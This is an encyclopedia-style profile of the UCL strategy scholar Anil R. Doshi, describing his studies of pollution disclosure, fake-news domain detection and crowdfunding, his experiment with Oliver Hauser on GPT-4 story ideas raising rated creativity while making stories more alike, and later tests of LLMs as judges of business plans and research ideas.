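# Anil R. Doshi: career and research on generative AI, creativity and decision-making

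## Doshi's career and the turn to generative AI

Anil R. Doshi is a strategy scholar at University College London's School of Management. He studies how the data and content available to people and firms change what they do. His best-known work is an experiment with Oliver Hauser, an economist at the University of Exeter. They first posted the paper as *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023) and published it in *Science Advances* a year later. Some of the writers in the experiment could get story ideas from an AI system. Readers rated their stories more highly than those written without AI help, but their stories were also more similar to one another.

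Doshi spent a decade in finance and startups, then researched pollution reports, fake news websites and crowdfunding before turning to generative AI.

### Education, industry and UCL

Doshi took a bachelor's degree in economics and government at Dartmouth College, in the class of 1998. He then spent more than ten years in industry before graduate school, according to Dartmouth Alumni Relations' *AI Talk by Professor Anil Doshi '98*, the notice for a talk he gave in London in May 2025. Coursalytics' *Anil Doshi*, a copy of an older UCL biography in a directory of executive courses, gives more detail on those years. Doshi worked in the Space and Satellite Group of the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, and at Ahab Capital Management, a hedge fund specialising in distressed assets. He also worked at Vencast, a startup that matched institutional investors with young companies and investment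 funds, and founded introPLAY, which developed community services to promote physical activity. Vencast connected investors with ventures, much like the crowdfunding platforms Doshi later studied, and commercial space is still among his listed interests.

Doshi earned his doctorate in the Technology and Operations Management unit of Harvard Business School. He was there by February 2011, the date on a draft of his first major paper, and was still at Harvard in October 2012, when two of his co-authors described that paper for a general audience in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012). He was an assistant professor in London by November 2020, according to a UCL press release, Pressat's *Machine learning tool developed to detect fake news domains when they register* (2020). Dartmouth Alumni Relations gave the same title in May 2025 and placed him in the school's Strategy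 and Entrepreneurship group. He has probably been promoted since, because ScholarLink's *Dr. Anil Doshi*, an undated profile on a site for university applicants, lists him as an associate professor. He has also been a visiting fellow at LMU Munich, in Tobias Kretschmer's research group on platforms as a form of organisation, according to CAS LMU's *Prof. Anil R. Doshi, Ph.D*.

### What firms do when they must publish their pollution

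An information environment is the data and content available to people or firms when they act, along with its source and reliability. Two identical factories may behave differently if neighbours can look up the emissions of only one. A government can change this environment by law, and Doshi's first major paper is about a case where one did.

The law set up the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of toxic emissions from American factories. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law does not require factories that report to cut their emissions. The hope is that neighbours, customers and activists will read the figures and put pressure on the worst polluters, which costs the government less than inspecting equipment or running a pollution tax.

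Doshi wrote *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (2013) with Glen Dowell, who studies management and organisations at Cornell, and Michael Toffel, a professor of business administration at Harvard. They asked which factories respond most to a mandatory disclosure law. Most earlier research had estimated the average effect of disclosure or looked at differences in firms' surroundings. They wanted to know what about the organisations themselves made some improve and others resist.

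Their opportunity came from a change in the rules. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added 243 chemicals to the register, which took the list from 363 to 606. Factories across the country had to start publishing figures for these chemicals at the same moment, and none of them had picked the date. The full method is set out in the February 2011 draft of *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*. The authors joined the EPA's records to a commercial database of business establishments, and so obtained 38,086 facilities over the years 1995 to 2000. Counting only the newly listed chemicals, they estimated an equation of this form:

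log(1 + releases) = a + b·t + c·(t × M) + controls + error

Here *a* is a separate constant for each facility, which accounts for everything about it that does not change, and *t* counts the years from 1995. *M* is 1 if the facility has the trait of interest and 0 if not. The controls are employment and production volume. The key coefficient is *c*, the yearly difference in trend between facilities with the trait and those without it. A negative *c* means that facilities with the trait did better.

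For facilities in the same city as their headquarters, *c* was −0.044, compared with a general trend *b* of 0.114. Over six years, that is a rise of 0.42 on the logarithmic scale for these facilities and 0.68 for the rest. The gap by ownership was larger, with a rise of 0.40 for facilities of privately held firms and 0.75 for those of publicly traded firms.

All of these numbers are increases. "Improvement" in the draft means a better trend than some other group's, so a facility could improve in this sense while reporting more toxic waste every year. The register also had no figures for the new chemicals before 1995, so the authors could compare kinds of facility but could not estimate how much pollution the disclosure itself prevented.

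The published findings on headquarters and ownership agree with the draft. Doshi and colleagues also found faster improvement at establishments with sister plants nearby, especially those in the same industry. Closeness may matter because managers care more about the firm's name in the town where they live, or because it is easier to send an engineer across town than across the country. In the draft, Doshi and colleagues said that they could not separate these two explanations. On ownership, they suggested that listed companies are under pressure to show short-term profits and so put off investments that pay back slowly.

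I would rely less on the finding about size than on the other two, because it reversed between the draft and the later working paper. In the draft's regressions, large facilities had somewhat better trends than small ones, but the difference lost statistical significance once the authors weighted air emissions by toxicity. In the Harvard working paper of the same title (2011, revised 2012), they divided the country by how many establishments a region has. Large establishments now did worse than small ones in sparse regions and about the same in dense ones. They suggested that a plant that dominates its area has enough local power to ignore complaints, which is a reasonable explanation.

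Disclosure depends on someone having a reason to read the figures and a way to apply pressure. In The Regulatory Review, Dowell and Toffel wrote that isolated plants, and large plants in rural areas, may need an incentive besides publicity. They were also unsure that disclosure would work for greenhouse gases, because toxic chemicals worry nearby residents, while the harm from carbon dioxide is spread across the planet.

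### Fake news sites and crowdfunding platforms

Doshi next studied what outsiders can do about people who set up websites to spread false stories. Regulators know where factories are and can require them to report, but nobody has that power over the people behind these websites. Doshi worked mainly with William Schmidt, an operations scholar then at Cornell and later at Emory University. Sharat Raghavan of the University of California, Berkeley, joined them for a 2020 working paper, *Real-Time Prediction of Online False Information Purveyors and their Characteristics*.

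Most systems for detecting false news analyse the articles or how people share them. Doshi said in the release that Pressat distributed that by the time such data exist, it may be too late. Registration data exist from the day somebody registers a web address. The three researchers trained a machine learning model on these records, using clues such as whether the owner had kept their identity private and, according to TechRadar's *New academic tool used to identify fake news domain names*, whether the owner had set up the site around the time of a newsworthy event. On sites connected with the 2016 US election, the model correctly identified 92% of the false-information sites and 96.2% of the others, before any of them had started operating.

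Those rates are high, but their practical value depends on how rare fake news sites are. If 100 out of every 10,000 new sites were fake, the model would catch 92 of them but also flag about 376 honest sites, so only about one flag in five would be right. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to look more closely at a site, which is roughly what the researchers proposed. They wanted platforms and regulators to begin with extra monitoring and warnings, and to consider shutting a site down only as a last step.

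Doshi and Schmidt (2024) built a more general argument on the tool in *Soft Governance Across Digital Platforms Using Transparency*. Many platforms deliberately keep their rules weak to protect open access or free speech, which leaves room for bad actors. Doshi and Schmidt proposed that an independent observer could run a classifier of this kind and share the findings. Under this approach, which they called "soft" governance, the observer cannot remove anything and only helps others tell legitimate sources from illegitimate ones. The observer can also share intermediate results instead of a final verdict, so that cautious and permissive platforms can each act on them in their own way.

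The people behind fake sites may adapt, for example by registering under a real name. Doshi and Schmidt examined this with a signalling game, a mathematical model in which one side knows its own type and the other has to infer it from visible behaviour. In such games, a signal stays informative only while the bad type would lose more than it gains by imitating the good type. Doshi had argued in 2020 that registration data are hard to manipulate, and the scheme works only if that remains true after the fakers learn what the observer is looking at.

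As with the pollution register, someone publishes information and leaves others to act on it. But a factory reports what it has already emitted, while the classifier predicts what a site will do. A wrong prediction can harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

Doshi's work on crowdfunding is a third case. In 2025 he published *How high-performance outliers affect relative entrepreneurial entry on competing crowdfunding platforms* as sole author in the *Strategic Entrepreneurship Journal*. He described the work that September in *Blockbuster Projects Send Waves Hitting All Platforms*, a post on Platform Papers, a blog about competition between platforms. The paper is not about AI, and it belongs with his earlier research despite its date, since he was already writing about crowdfunding outliers in 2014.

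Doshi studied how entrepreneurs choose between crowdfunding platforms after one project raises an extraordinary sum. Kickstarter vetted projects and paid out only if a project reached its goal, while Indiegogo admitted almost anyone and let them keep whatever they raised. Doshi found that after a blockbuster on either platform, entry rose more on Indiegogo than on Kickstarter. The extra entrants on Indiegogo were disproportionately weak projects, while Kickstarter drew relatively more projects in categories that need a lot of capital. The effect of a blockbuster therefore depended on each platform's rules. Doshi counted a project as low in quality if it received no pledges, so some decent projects may have ended up in that group only because the number of projects on Indiegogo made them hard to find.

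### The turn in 2023

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other content in response to a request. A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. When someone types a request, the model produces a likely next piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The resulting passage is usually new, but everyone who asks the same model for ideas is drawing on the same learned patterns, which is important for the research that followed.

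Doshi and Hauser dated their first working paper on generative AI 8 August 2023, a little over eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and posted it six days later. This work overlapped with Doshi's older research, as Doshi and Schmidt's paper on soft governance, submitted in January 2023, did not appear until March 2024. Doshi went on to test LLMs as judges of business plans and as a source of research ideas, and worked with Alastair Moore on a scheme for describing tasks that people and AI share.

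According to the 2025 biography from Dartmouth Alumni Relations, Doshi studies how "data and information environments affect actor behaviors", with AI output as a new kind of data and content. By that description, the story experiment follows naturally from his earlier work. Both the disclosure study and the story experiment look at what people do with material they did not have before, whether a regulator adds chemicals to a register or a researcher offers writers a few ideas from an LLM. Both also deal with uneven effects. The disclosure study was about which factories respond most, and Doshi and Hauser found that the less creative writers gained most from the AI's ideas.

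That description is partly hindsight, though. In the older biography that Coursalytics reproduces, Doshi studies the management of digital platforms and how firms handle social media. Information appears there as something that platforms gather and spread faster than before, but not yet as the overall theme of his research. His methods have also changed, from using records of what firms and website owners had done to running an experiment on individual people with Hauser. The older work was largely about whether information is accurate or its source legitimate, and these questions hardly arise for a story idea, which can be dull or derivative but not false. Doshi seems to have kept the same question while changing nearly everything else about his research. His concern with deception also returns in a later post about bad actors and AI.

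Doshi teaches the core data analytics class in the UCL MBA and a strategy and analytics module for master's students, and he won the MBA's Best Teacher Award three years running. He also leads a series of workshops on using generative AI, according to ScholarLink. In May 2025 UCL hosted the AI Plus Management Doctoral Consortium, which Doshi organised with Hauser, Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School and Pinar Ozcan of Oxford's Saïd Business School.

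## The short-story experiment with Oliver Hauser

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested in one experiment whether an idea from an LLM could help a stuck writer get started and whether it could limit the writer to a plot much like the ones other people have received. They found evidence for both.

### Creativity in one story and variety across many

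Individual creativity is how novel and useful readers judge one person's work to be. Doshi and Hauser measured novelty by asking readers how novel, original and rare a story was. They adapted usefulness to fiction by treating it as a story's promise as a book. Readers rated how well the story suited its intended audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a complete book, and how likely a publisher would be to have it developed. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 9, and the novelty and usefulness scores were each the average of three answers.

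Collective diversity is how much a group's works differ from one another, so a reader cannot see it in a single story. Suppose ten people each write a story about the sea from a weak idea of their own, then rewrite it using the same good idea, about a crew following an old treasure map. Anyone who reads one of the new stories will probably prefer it to the old version. But all ten stories are now about a treasure map, so collective diversity has fallen even though individual creativity has risen.

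### How the experiment worked

Doshi and Hauser recruited writers in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had 293 stories after excluding three writers who admitted using AI when they were not supposed to. Everyone first took the divergent association task (DAT), a short creativity test that involves naming ten words as different from one another as possible. For example, "cat, justice, volcano" would be a better start than "cat, dog, hamster". Each writer then wrote a story of exactly eight sentences for readers aged about 15 to 24, about a randomly assigned topic of an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet.

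The experiment also randomly assigned 95 writers to work without AI, 100 to a group that could request one story idea, and 98 to a group that could request up to five. Clicking a button sent GPT-4 a fixed request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the topic. Writers could not change the request, converse with the model, or copy and paste its idea. Of the writers who had the option, 88.4% used it at least once, and those who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average. The main analysis compared all writers who had the option, whether or not they used it, with those who did not have it. This avoids bias from any differences between writers who ask for help and those who don't.

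Another 600 people then read six stories each and gave 3,519 evaluations, between 9 and 14 per story. They rated the stories before learning anything about AI. Doshi and Hauser then told them whether the writer had used AI, showed them the idea, and asked how much the story belonged to the writer.

### Readers' ratings

The table gives the change in ratings compared with the writers who had no AI.

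| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, low-DAT writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, low-DAT writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |

These are small changes on a nine-point scale. Stories written without AI averaged 3.85 for novelty and 5.02 for usefulness, and those in the five-idea group scored 0.31 and 0.45 points higher. The writer's group accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The average effect is clear, but a writer's access to AI is a weak predictor of how good any one story will be. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, though not funnier.

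Writers with high DAT scores gained hardly anything from the AI's ideas. Without AI, each extra point on the DAT was associated with a usefulness score 0.045 points higher, and in the five-idea group that relationship disappeared. The AI's ideas brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones, but Doshi and Hauser found no sign that the ideas improved the best stories. For novelty, this levelling appeared only in the five-idea group, while with one idea the gain was about the same whatever the writer's DAT score.

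Once readers knew about the AI, they gave writers less credit. They gave ownership scores that were 25.4% lower to writers with access to one AI idea and 31.0% lower to those with access to five. Most still did not think it was unethical to use AI in writing a story. Readers did not rate the stories' creativity again after learning about the AI, so the experiment did not test whether the higher ratings would hold if the stories were labeled "written with AI".

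### Measuring sameness

To compare stories, Doshi and Hauser used embeddings from OpenAI. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, which a model has learned to choose so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Such a list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

similarity = 100 × (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

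A · B means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |A| is the length of the arrow. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 100 × 24 / 25, or 96, and two arrows in exactly the same direction score 100. The DAT score uses the same idea in reverse, rising with the distance between the ten words.

Doshi and Hauser calculated each story's similarity to the average of all the other stories in its group. Without AI, the mean score was already 89.96, presumably because everyone was writing a very short adventure on one of three topics. Access to one AI idea raised it by 0.871 points, and access to five raised it by 0.718. To give a sense of scale, they expressed these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.10-point range between the highest and lowest scores in the human-only group.

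The paper's standard errors imply that human-only scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the rise in similarity was a moderate effect of roughly half a standard deviation. It is probably too small to notice from reading two or three stories. The 10.7% figure does not mean that the stories became 10.7% more alike, and the rise is about 1% of the average score. Neither percentage is very informative, because the scores are bunched near the top of the scale and the range depends on just two extreme stories.

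The likely cause is that writers stayed close to the ideas the model gave them. Stories by people who used an AI idea had an average similarity of 87.6 to that idea. Doshi and Hauser also paired human-only stories, and stories by people who had declined an AI idea, with random AI ideas on the same topic. Both groups averaged 82.9.

### The limits of the design

Doshi and Hauser acknowledged that they had tested only one kind of very short text, with ordinary participants instead of professional writers and no reward for doing well. The writers also could not converse with the model or control the prompt. Doshi and Hauser argued that writers who could steer the model would probably benefit more, so the measured gains are likely to be a lower bound.

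This is reasonable for the ratings but not for similarity, because people who write their own prompts might ask the model for different things and end up with more varied stories than the experiment produced. Doshi and Hauser suggested varying the prompts in future work, and they noted that the technology of the time might soon become obsolete. GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model when they ran the study and is now several generations old. The similarity finding therefore comes from one old model answering one fixed request, and later work has to establish whether it applies more widely.

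### Does the narrowing persist?

The experiment has been replicated at least once, in a Chinese-language version described in *Epitome* (2025), a paper about a platform for running social science experiments. Less creative writers again gained the most, and stories written with AI help were 9–11% more similar than those of the control group.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI produced more creative work (g = 0.27) and less diverse work (g = −0.86) than people without it. The loss of diversity looks large, but the estimate rests on six experiments from four studies, and two of those experiments come from Doshi and Hauser's paper, so it is only partly independent support for their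 findings. For creative writing alone, the effect on creativity was close to zero (g = 0.05).

Newer models still repeat themselves. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared unaided human work with the output of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short stories, marketing slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Their measure was a ratio:

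ρ = (1 − average similarity of AI works) / (1 − average similarity of human works)

A model with ρ = 1 is as varied as people. ρ was below 1 for all nine combinations of model and task, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.49 for stories. The size of the gap depends heavily on how similarity is measured. When Azad and Baten compared only plot summaries, ρ for stories rose to between 0.51 and 0.59. For object uses, they counted how often two answers contained the same underlying idea, and ρ was between 0.72 and 0.94. They tested the models without human writers, so their results show how alike the models' suggestions are, not how alike people's finished work would be.

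The most direct challenge to Doshi and Hauser's result comes from an experiment that varied the prompt. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) argued that stories in the original study converged because every AI idea came from the same prompt. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the style of ten invented characters, including a technology-loving comedy fan from the Caribbean, and gave these plots to writers in a similar experiment. Similarity did not rise; the estimated changes were −0.49 points with one idea and −0.36 with up to five, neither distinguishable from zero.

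Wan and Kalman had only 97 stories and acknowledged that their study was underpowered. Even so, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly one point, narrow enough to exclude increases as large as those in the original study. The lack of a group that received ideas from the uniform prompt is a bigger problem. Wan and Kalman also used a different model from Doshi and Hauser, so the personas may not be the only cause of the result.

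Azad and Baten found that persona prompts increased diversity in eight of their nine combinations. For GPT-5.4's slogans, ρ rose from 0.18 to 0.93. But in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave three models the backgrounds of real participants, and every simulated group still produced less varied metaphors than every human group.

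AI's effect on variety also depends on which part of the work it does. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors and short explanations of them. When GPT-4o suggested the metaphors, they became more alike. When people invented their own and used the model only to help explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style.

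Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, reached a similar conclusion with stories that passed through stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Chains made up only of AI agents wrote more creative but less diverse stories than chains of people. Having a person do either the planning or the revising increased diversity, but creativity fell only when the person did the revising.

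Evidence on real interaction is mixed. In an experiment described in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas were more varied after an AI asked them questions about those ideas. An AI that offered suggestions narrowed the range when people were thinking of uses for objects, but not when they were inventing products. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), in which participants repeatedly chose, changed and shared stories, reports another contrary result. AI-only networks showed greater creativity and diversity at first.

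By contrast, McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed two members of a Penn State team that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns at storytelling and at thinking of uses for objects. Ideas were more alike among the people working with AI, even when the researchers left out the partner's contributions. The AI at first seemed to make the work more original, but its ideas were about four times as long as the human ones, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The study shows that a chatbot is a worse source of variety than another person, but not that it is worse than having no partner, since the study didn't include people working alone.

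### Is it a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves the group worse off when everyone makes it. Doshi and Hauser saw a parallel in their results. As they put it in PsyPost's *New study on AI assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, people who want to improve their writing may turn to AI, but if everybody does, the collective novelty of ideas falls. The argument has four premises:

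1. Writers get better ratings when they use AI ideas.
2. They notice this and use AI more.
3. As more of them do so, the pool of stories narrows.
4. The narrowing is a loss, and a large enough one to outweigh the improvement in individual stories.

The experiment supports the claim that AI improves ratings, at least for the average writer. Writers with high DAT scores had little to gain, so they would have little reason to use it.

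The experiment offers much less support for the claim that writers notice. Their ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the three groups, and those who thought less of their stories were no more likely to have used AI. Each person wrote a single story and never saw the readers' scores, so nobody could learn from the result and choose again. In real life, writers might find out from editors or sales. They might also adopt AI because it saves time. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, found that people finished sooner when an AI wrote the first draft.

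Doshi and Hauser tested the narrowing only by comparing groups in which either everyone or no one had access to AI. Nguyen and colleagues worked out what happens in between. If a share x of people use AI, the average difference between two works picked at random is:

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

D_H is the average difference between two unaided works, D_A between two works made with AI, and D_HA between one of each. If, for illustration, these were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65, diversity would be 0.60 when nobody used AI, 0.61 when a fifth of people did, and 0.40 when everyone did. A few AI users would add variety because their work differs from everyone else's, but diversity would drop below its starting level once more than a third of people used AI. In their data on stories and scientific hypotheses, Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity generally fell as adoption rose.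 It fell most steeply when people simply copied the AI's answer, and less steeply when they worked with the AI in more detail or drew on a mixture of models and prompts.

Nobody in the experiment bore a cost from sameness. Each reader saw six stories out of 293 and judged them one at a time, so a reader could hardly have grown tired of a repeated plot. Azad and Baten modelled such a cost without measuring it. In their model, a person who uses AI while X others use the same system loses

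γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

where γ is the value of being distinctive and Δ is how much more alike the AI's works are than human ones. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.331. One other user then costs a person 28% of the value of being distinctive, and ten others cost 96%. These figures treat a gap in average similarity as if it were the chance that two works clash, which is a strong assumption.

The model also shows that the argument depends on who bears the loss. In Azad and Baten's version, the people who use AI bear it, so they have a reason to stop once the field gets crowded, which limits adoption. The downward spiral that Doshi and Hauser described requires the loss to fall mostly on others, such as readers who find less variety in the bookshop, because then no individual writer has a reason to hold back. Either way, the size of the loss depends on γ, which Azad and Baten left unknown. It may be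 large for a company choosing a slogan and close to zero for someone writing an eight-sentence story.

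## AI as a judge of business plans and a source of research ideas

In the short-story experiment, an AI supplied ideas and people judged the results. Doshi and his UCL colleagues Emil Mirzayev and Bart Vanneste, together with Jason Bell of Oxford, have since tested whether LLMs rank business plans the way experts do. With Matthias Tröbinger and Sen Chai, Doshi also studied how researchers respond to an LLM's suggestions for their own work. These are separate questions, because an LLM could rank plans well and still produce poor ideas, and people could welcome ideas that a good judge would reject.

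### Ranking business models

Managers often have to choose a strategy before anyone can know whether it will work, and they may be unable to reverse the choice. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined whether LLMs could help by predicting which alternatives are worth more. It reports two studies, each using 60 business models, or descriptions of what a company would offer and how it would make money. The first study used business models written by an AI, and the second used ones that people had entered in a competition.

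According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the evaluators compared pairs of plans from the same industry and picked the one more likely to succeed in each pair. A plan's rank depended on the share of its comparisons that it won. There were ten industries, so an even split would put six plans, and 15 possible pairs, in each. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Doshi and his co-authors told them to answer as a founder, an investor or an industry expert. The prompts included a basic request and a chain-of-thought version, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers.

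Each LLM evaluated the pairs of plans in both orders, which showed whether it chose the same plan each time.

| Plans | LLM and prompt | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 80.9% |
| AI-written | Claude 2, basic | 42.2% |
| Competition entries | Llama 3, basic | 78.1% |
| Competition entries | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 29.9% |

Tossing a coin for every answer would give 50%, so two of these scores are worse than guessing. A preference for one position can cause this. An LLM that ignored the plans and chose the same position about 82% of the time would score 29.9%. Some of the LLMs leaned towards the first plan and others towards the second. Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help, since it produced the best score for the AI-written plans and the worst for the competition entries.

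The AI evaluations agreed more closely with the experts' when Doshi and colleagues combined them across all the LLMs, roles and prompts. The combined scores had a Pearson correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' scores in both studies, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores followed a straight line exactly. Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the plans, was 0.463 for the AI-written plans, apparently about what human non-experts achieved, and 0.72 for the competition entries. Competition entries probably varied more in quality than plans from a single source, which would make them easier to rank.

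The combined AI also picked the experts' favourite plan in five of the ten industries in the first study and four in the second. Non-experts did so in two industries in the first study. With six plans per industry, choosing at random would match the experts in four or more industries about 7% of the time, and in five or more less than 2% of the time. The AI's picks were probably better than chance, but they differed from the experts' favourite in at least half the industries in each study.

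### Why combining judgements helps

Aggregation means combining many separate judgements into one, for example by averaging rankings. Suppose each judgement is the right answer plus some error. The errors have variance v, a measure of how widely they spread, and any two of them have correlation r. The average of n judgements then has error variance

(1/n²) × (nv + n(n − 1)rv) = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With n = 10 and r = 0.3, the error variance is 0.37v, so ten judgements remove almost two-thirds of it. A hundred judgements reduce it to 0.307v, but no number of judgements brings it below 0.3v, because the judges' shared errors do not cancel out. At that point, reducing the correlation helps more than adding judgements. With r = 0.1, ten judgements have an error variance of 0.19v.

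Asking for more evaluations raises n, and mixing LLMs, roles and prompts can lower r. Doshi and colleagues found that the number of evaluations mattered more and that variety helped modestly. Part of the reason may be that LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so an LLM playing an investor makes many of the same mistakes as one playing a founder. This would be the same lack of variety that made the short stories alike, and here it would limit the value of a panel.

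The formula also leaves out bias, which is error that always goes in the same direction. Position bias is easy to deal with by showing each pair in both orders, so that it helps each plan once and hurts it once. But if every LLM overrates confident writing, confidently written plans gain in every comparison, and running more evaluations won't correct the error.

### Agreement with experts and good decisions

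The paper measured how closely the AI's scores matched the experts' scores, but the experts may be wrong about which businesses succeed. Suppose the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual success, a figure chosen only for the example. If the AI has no information about success beyond what it shares with the experts, its scores have a correlation with success of 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2. Without that assumption, the correlation could mathematically be anything from −0.51 to 0.91, so an AI with the same level of agreement could be much better than the experts or actively misleading.

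LLMs are also trained on a great deal of what investors and business writers have published. If experts overvalue a fashionable kind of company, an LLM may overvalue it too, and the shared mistake will count as agreement. Comparing predictions with real companies' outcomes would be a better test, but a slow one. It would also be incomplete, because nobody finds out how unfunded plans would have done.

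Experts do not even agree much with one another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making*, a study of how LLMs handle ambiguous business problems, 16 experts gave scores from 1 to 5. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.158 between two of these experts. This is probably an extreme case, because many scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a meaningful ranking. Averaging makes scores more reliable for people as well as LLMs. If 0.158 is treated as the correlation between any two experts, a standard formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average score of a 16-person panel. A panel can therefore be a fairly stable measure of what experts think in common, even when one member's scores are a poor predictor of another's.

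This makes it misleading to say that an AI agrees with experts more than they agree among themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports such a result, but cautions that the LLMs' scores were compared with the majority vote of the human annotators, which smooths out individual quirks, while each annotator was compared with another individual.

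Agreement can still be useful. If an AI ranks proposals much as a panel would, a company can save the money it would otherwise pay the panel to screen hundreds of them, whether or not the panel is right. Doshi and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that managers combine the AI's evaluations with human ones. The evidence is weaker for letting an AI overrule a panel, because a test that uses the panel's view as the correct answer counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake.

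### Newer models and other tests

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, also found that an LLM's evaluations of business plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors. That makes the finding more credible, though here too, agreement with investors doesn't show that the businesses would succeed. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted strategic questions into four levels: what will happen if a trend continues, what a familiar action would do, what a new but comparable action would do, and what new way of thinking about the business would make some goal possible. They expect AI to enter strategy where "its performance is most measurable", which may not be where the reasoning is simplest. Choosing between companies that don't exist yet belongs near the highest level, and the results take years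 to measure. If they are right, organisations should be slow to rely on AI for such choices, even if it reasons well.

The LLMs that Doshi and his co-authors tested are now several generations old, so the 80.9% figure does not show how consistent current models are. Researchers still guard against the same bias. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged pairs of research ideas, with each pair presented in both orders. The judges were also instructed to disregard length and formatting.

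One-sided errors also persist. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human majority overall, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But in all seven cases where it disagreed with the annotators about the completeness of an answer, it was stricter. If its errors were as likely to be lenient as strict, all seven would fall in the same direction less than 2% of the time. Averaging repeated ratings from Gemini would probably not remove this strictness.

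A much larger test, of scientific ideas instead of business plans, found weaker agreement. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge LLM-generated ideas based on their own papers, and 6,749 did so. Automated judges, including the most advanced models in the study, agreed only weakly with them. Telling a model to act as a scientist brought marginal gains, which fits the modest benefit of roles in the business study. Training on the scientists' own ratings helped more, and a fairly small model trained this way, Qwen3-14B, did up to 27% better than the leading models. So LLMs may disagree with experts partly because they have not learned the experts' tastes, a problem that averaging, which reduces random error, cannot solve.

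*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a field experiment on screening innovations, supports using AI to standardise decisions on objective criteria while keeping people in charge of subjective ones. Judging which business plan is more likely to succeed involves both kinds of criteria, such as whether a plan gives a price and whether customers will care. Someone must also define success before the plans can be ranked. In a study described in *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 proposed objectives for organisations. Many were viable, but their overall quality fell short without human intervention.

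*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared how well GPT-4 and people find past business situations comparable to a current problem. GPT-4 found more of the relevant comparisons than people did but also included more bad ones. This suggests that AI should propose options and people should select from them, whereas Doshi and his co-authors had AI do the selecting. The results are compatible, because an average of many AI judgements can be useful even when a single one accepts too many bad options.

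### AI suggestions for researchers

In a 2026 paper in *Research Policy*, Doshi, Tröbinger and Chai studied how people judge AI suggestions. An earlier version was titled *Generative AI in scientific ideation*. The 310 researchers in the study saw zero, one or three AI suggestions, and 28 of them took part in a follow-up. The design resembles that of the short-story experiment, but the suggestions built on each researcher's own work rather than one fixed request, which should make two researchers less likely to receive the same idea.

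Less experienced researchers took up more of the AI's suggestions and rated the results higher. Less creative writers also gained more in the story experiment, but there strangers who did not know about the AI judged the stories. The researchers rated ideas they had helped to produce, so their higher ratings could reflect either better ideas or more lenient judging.

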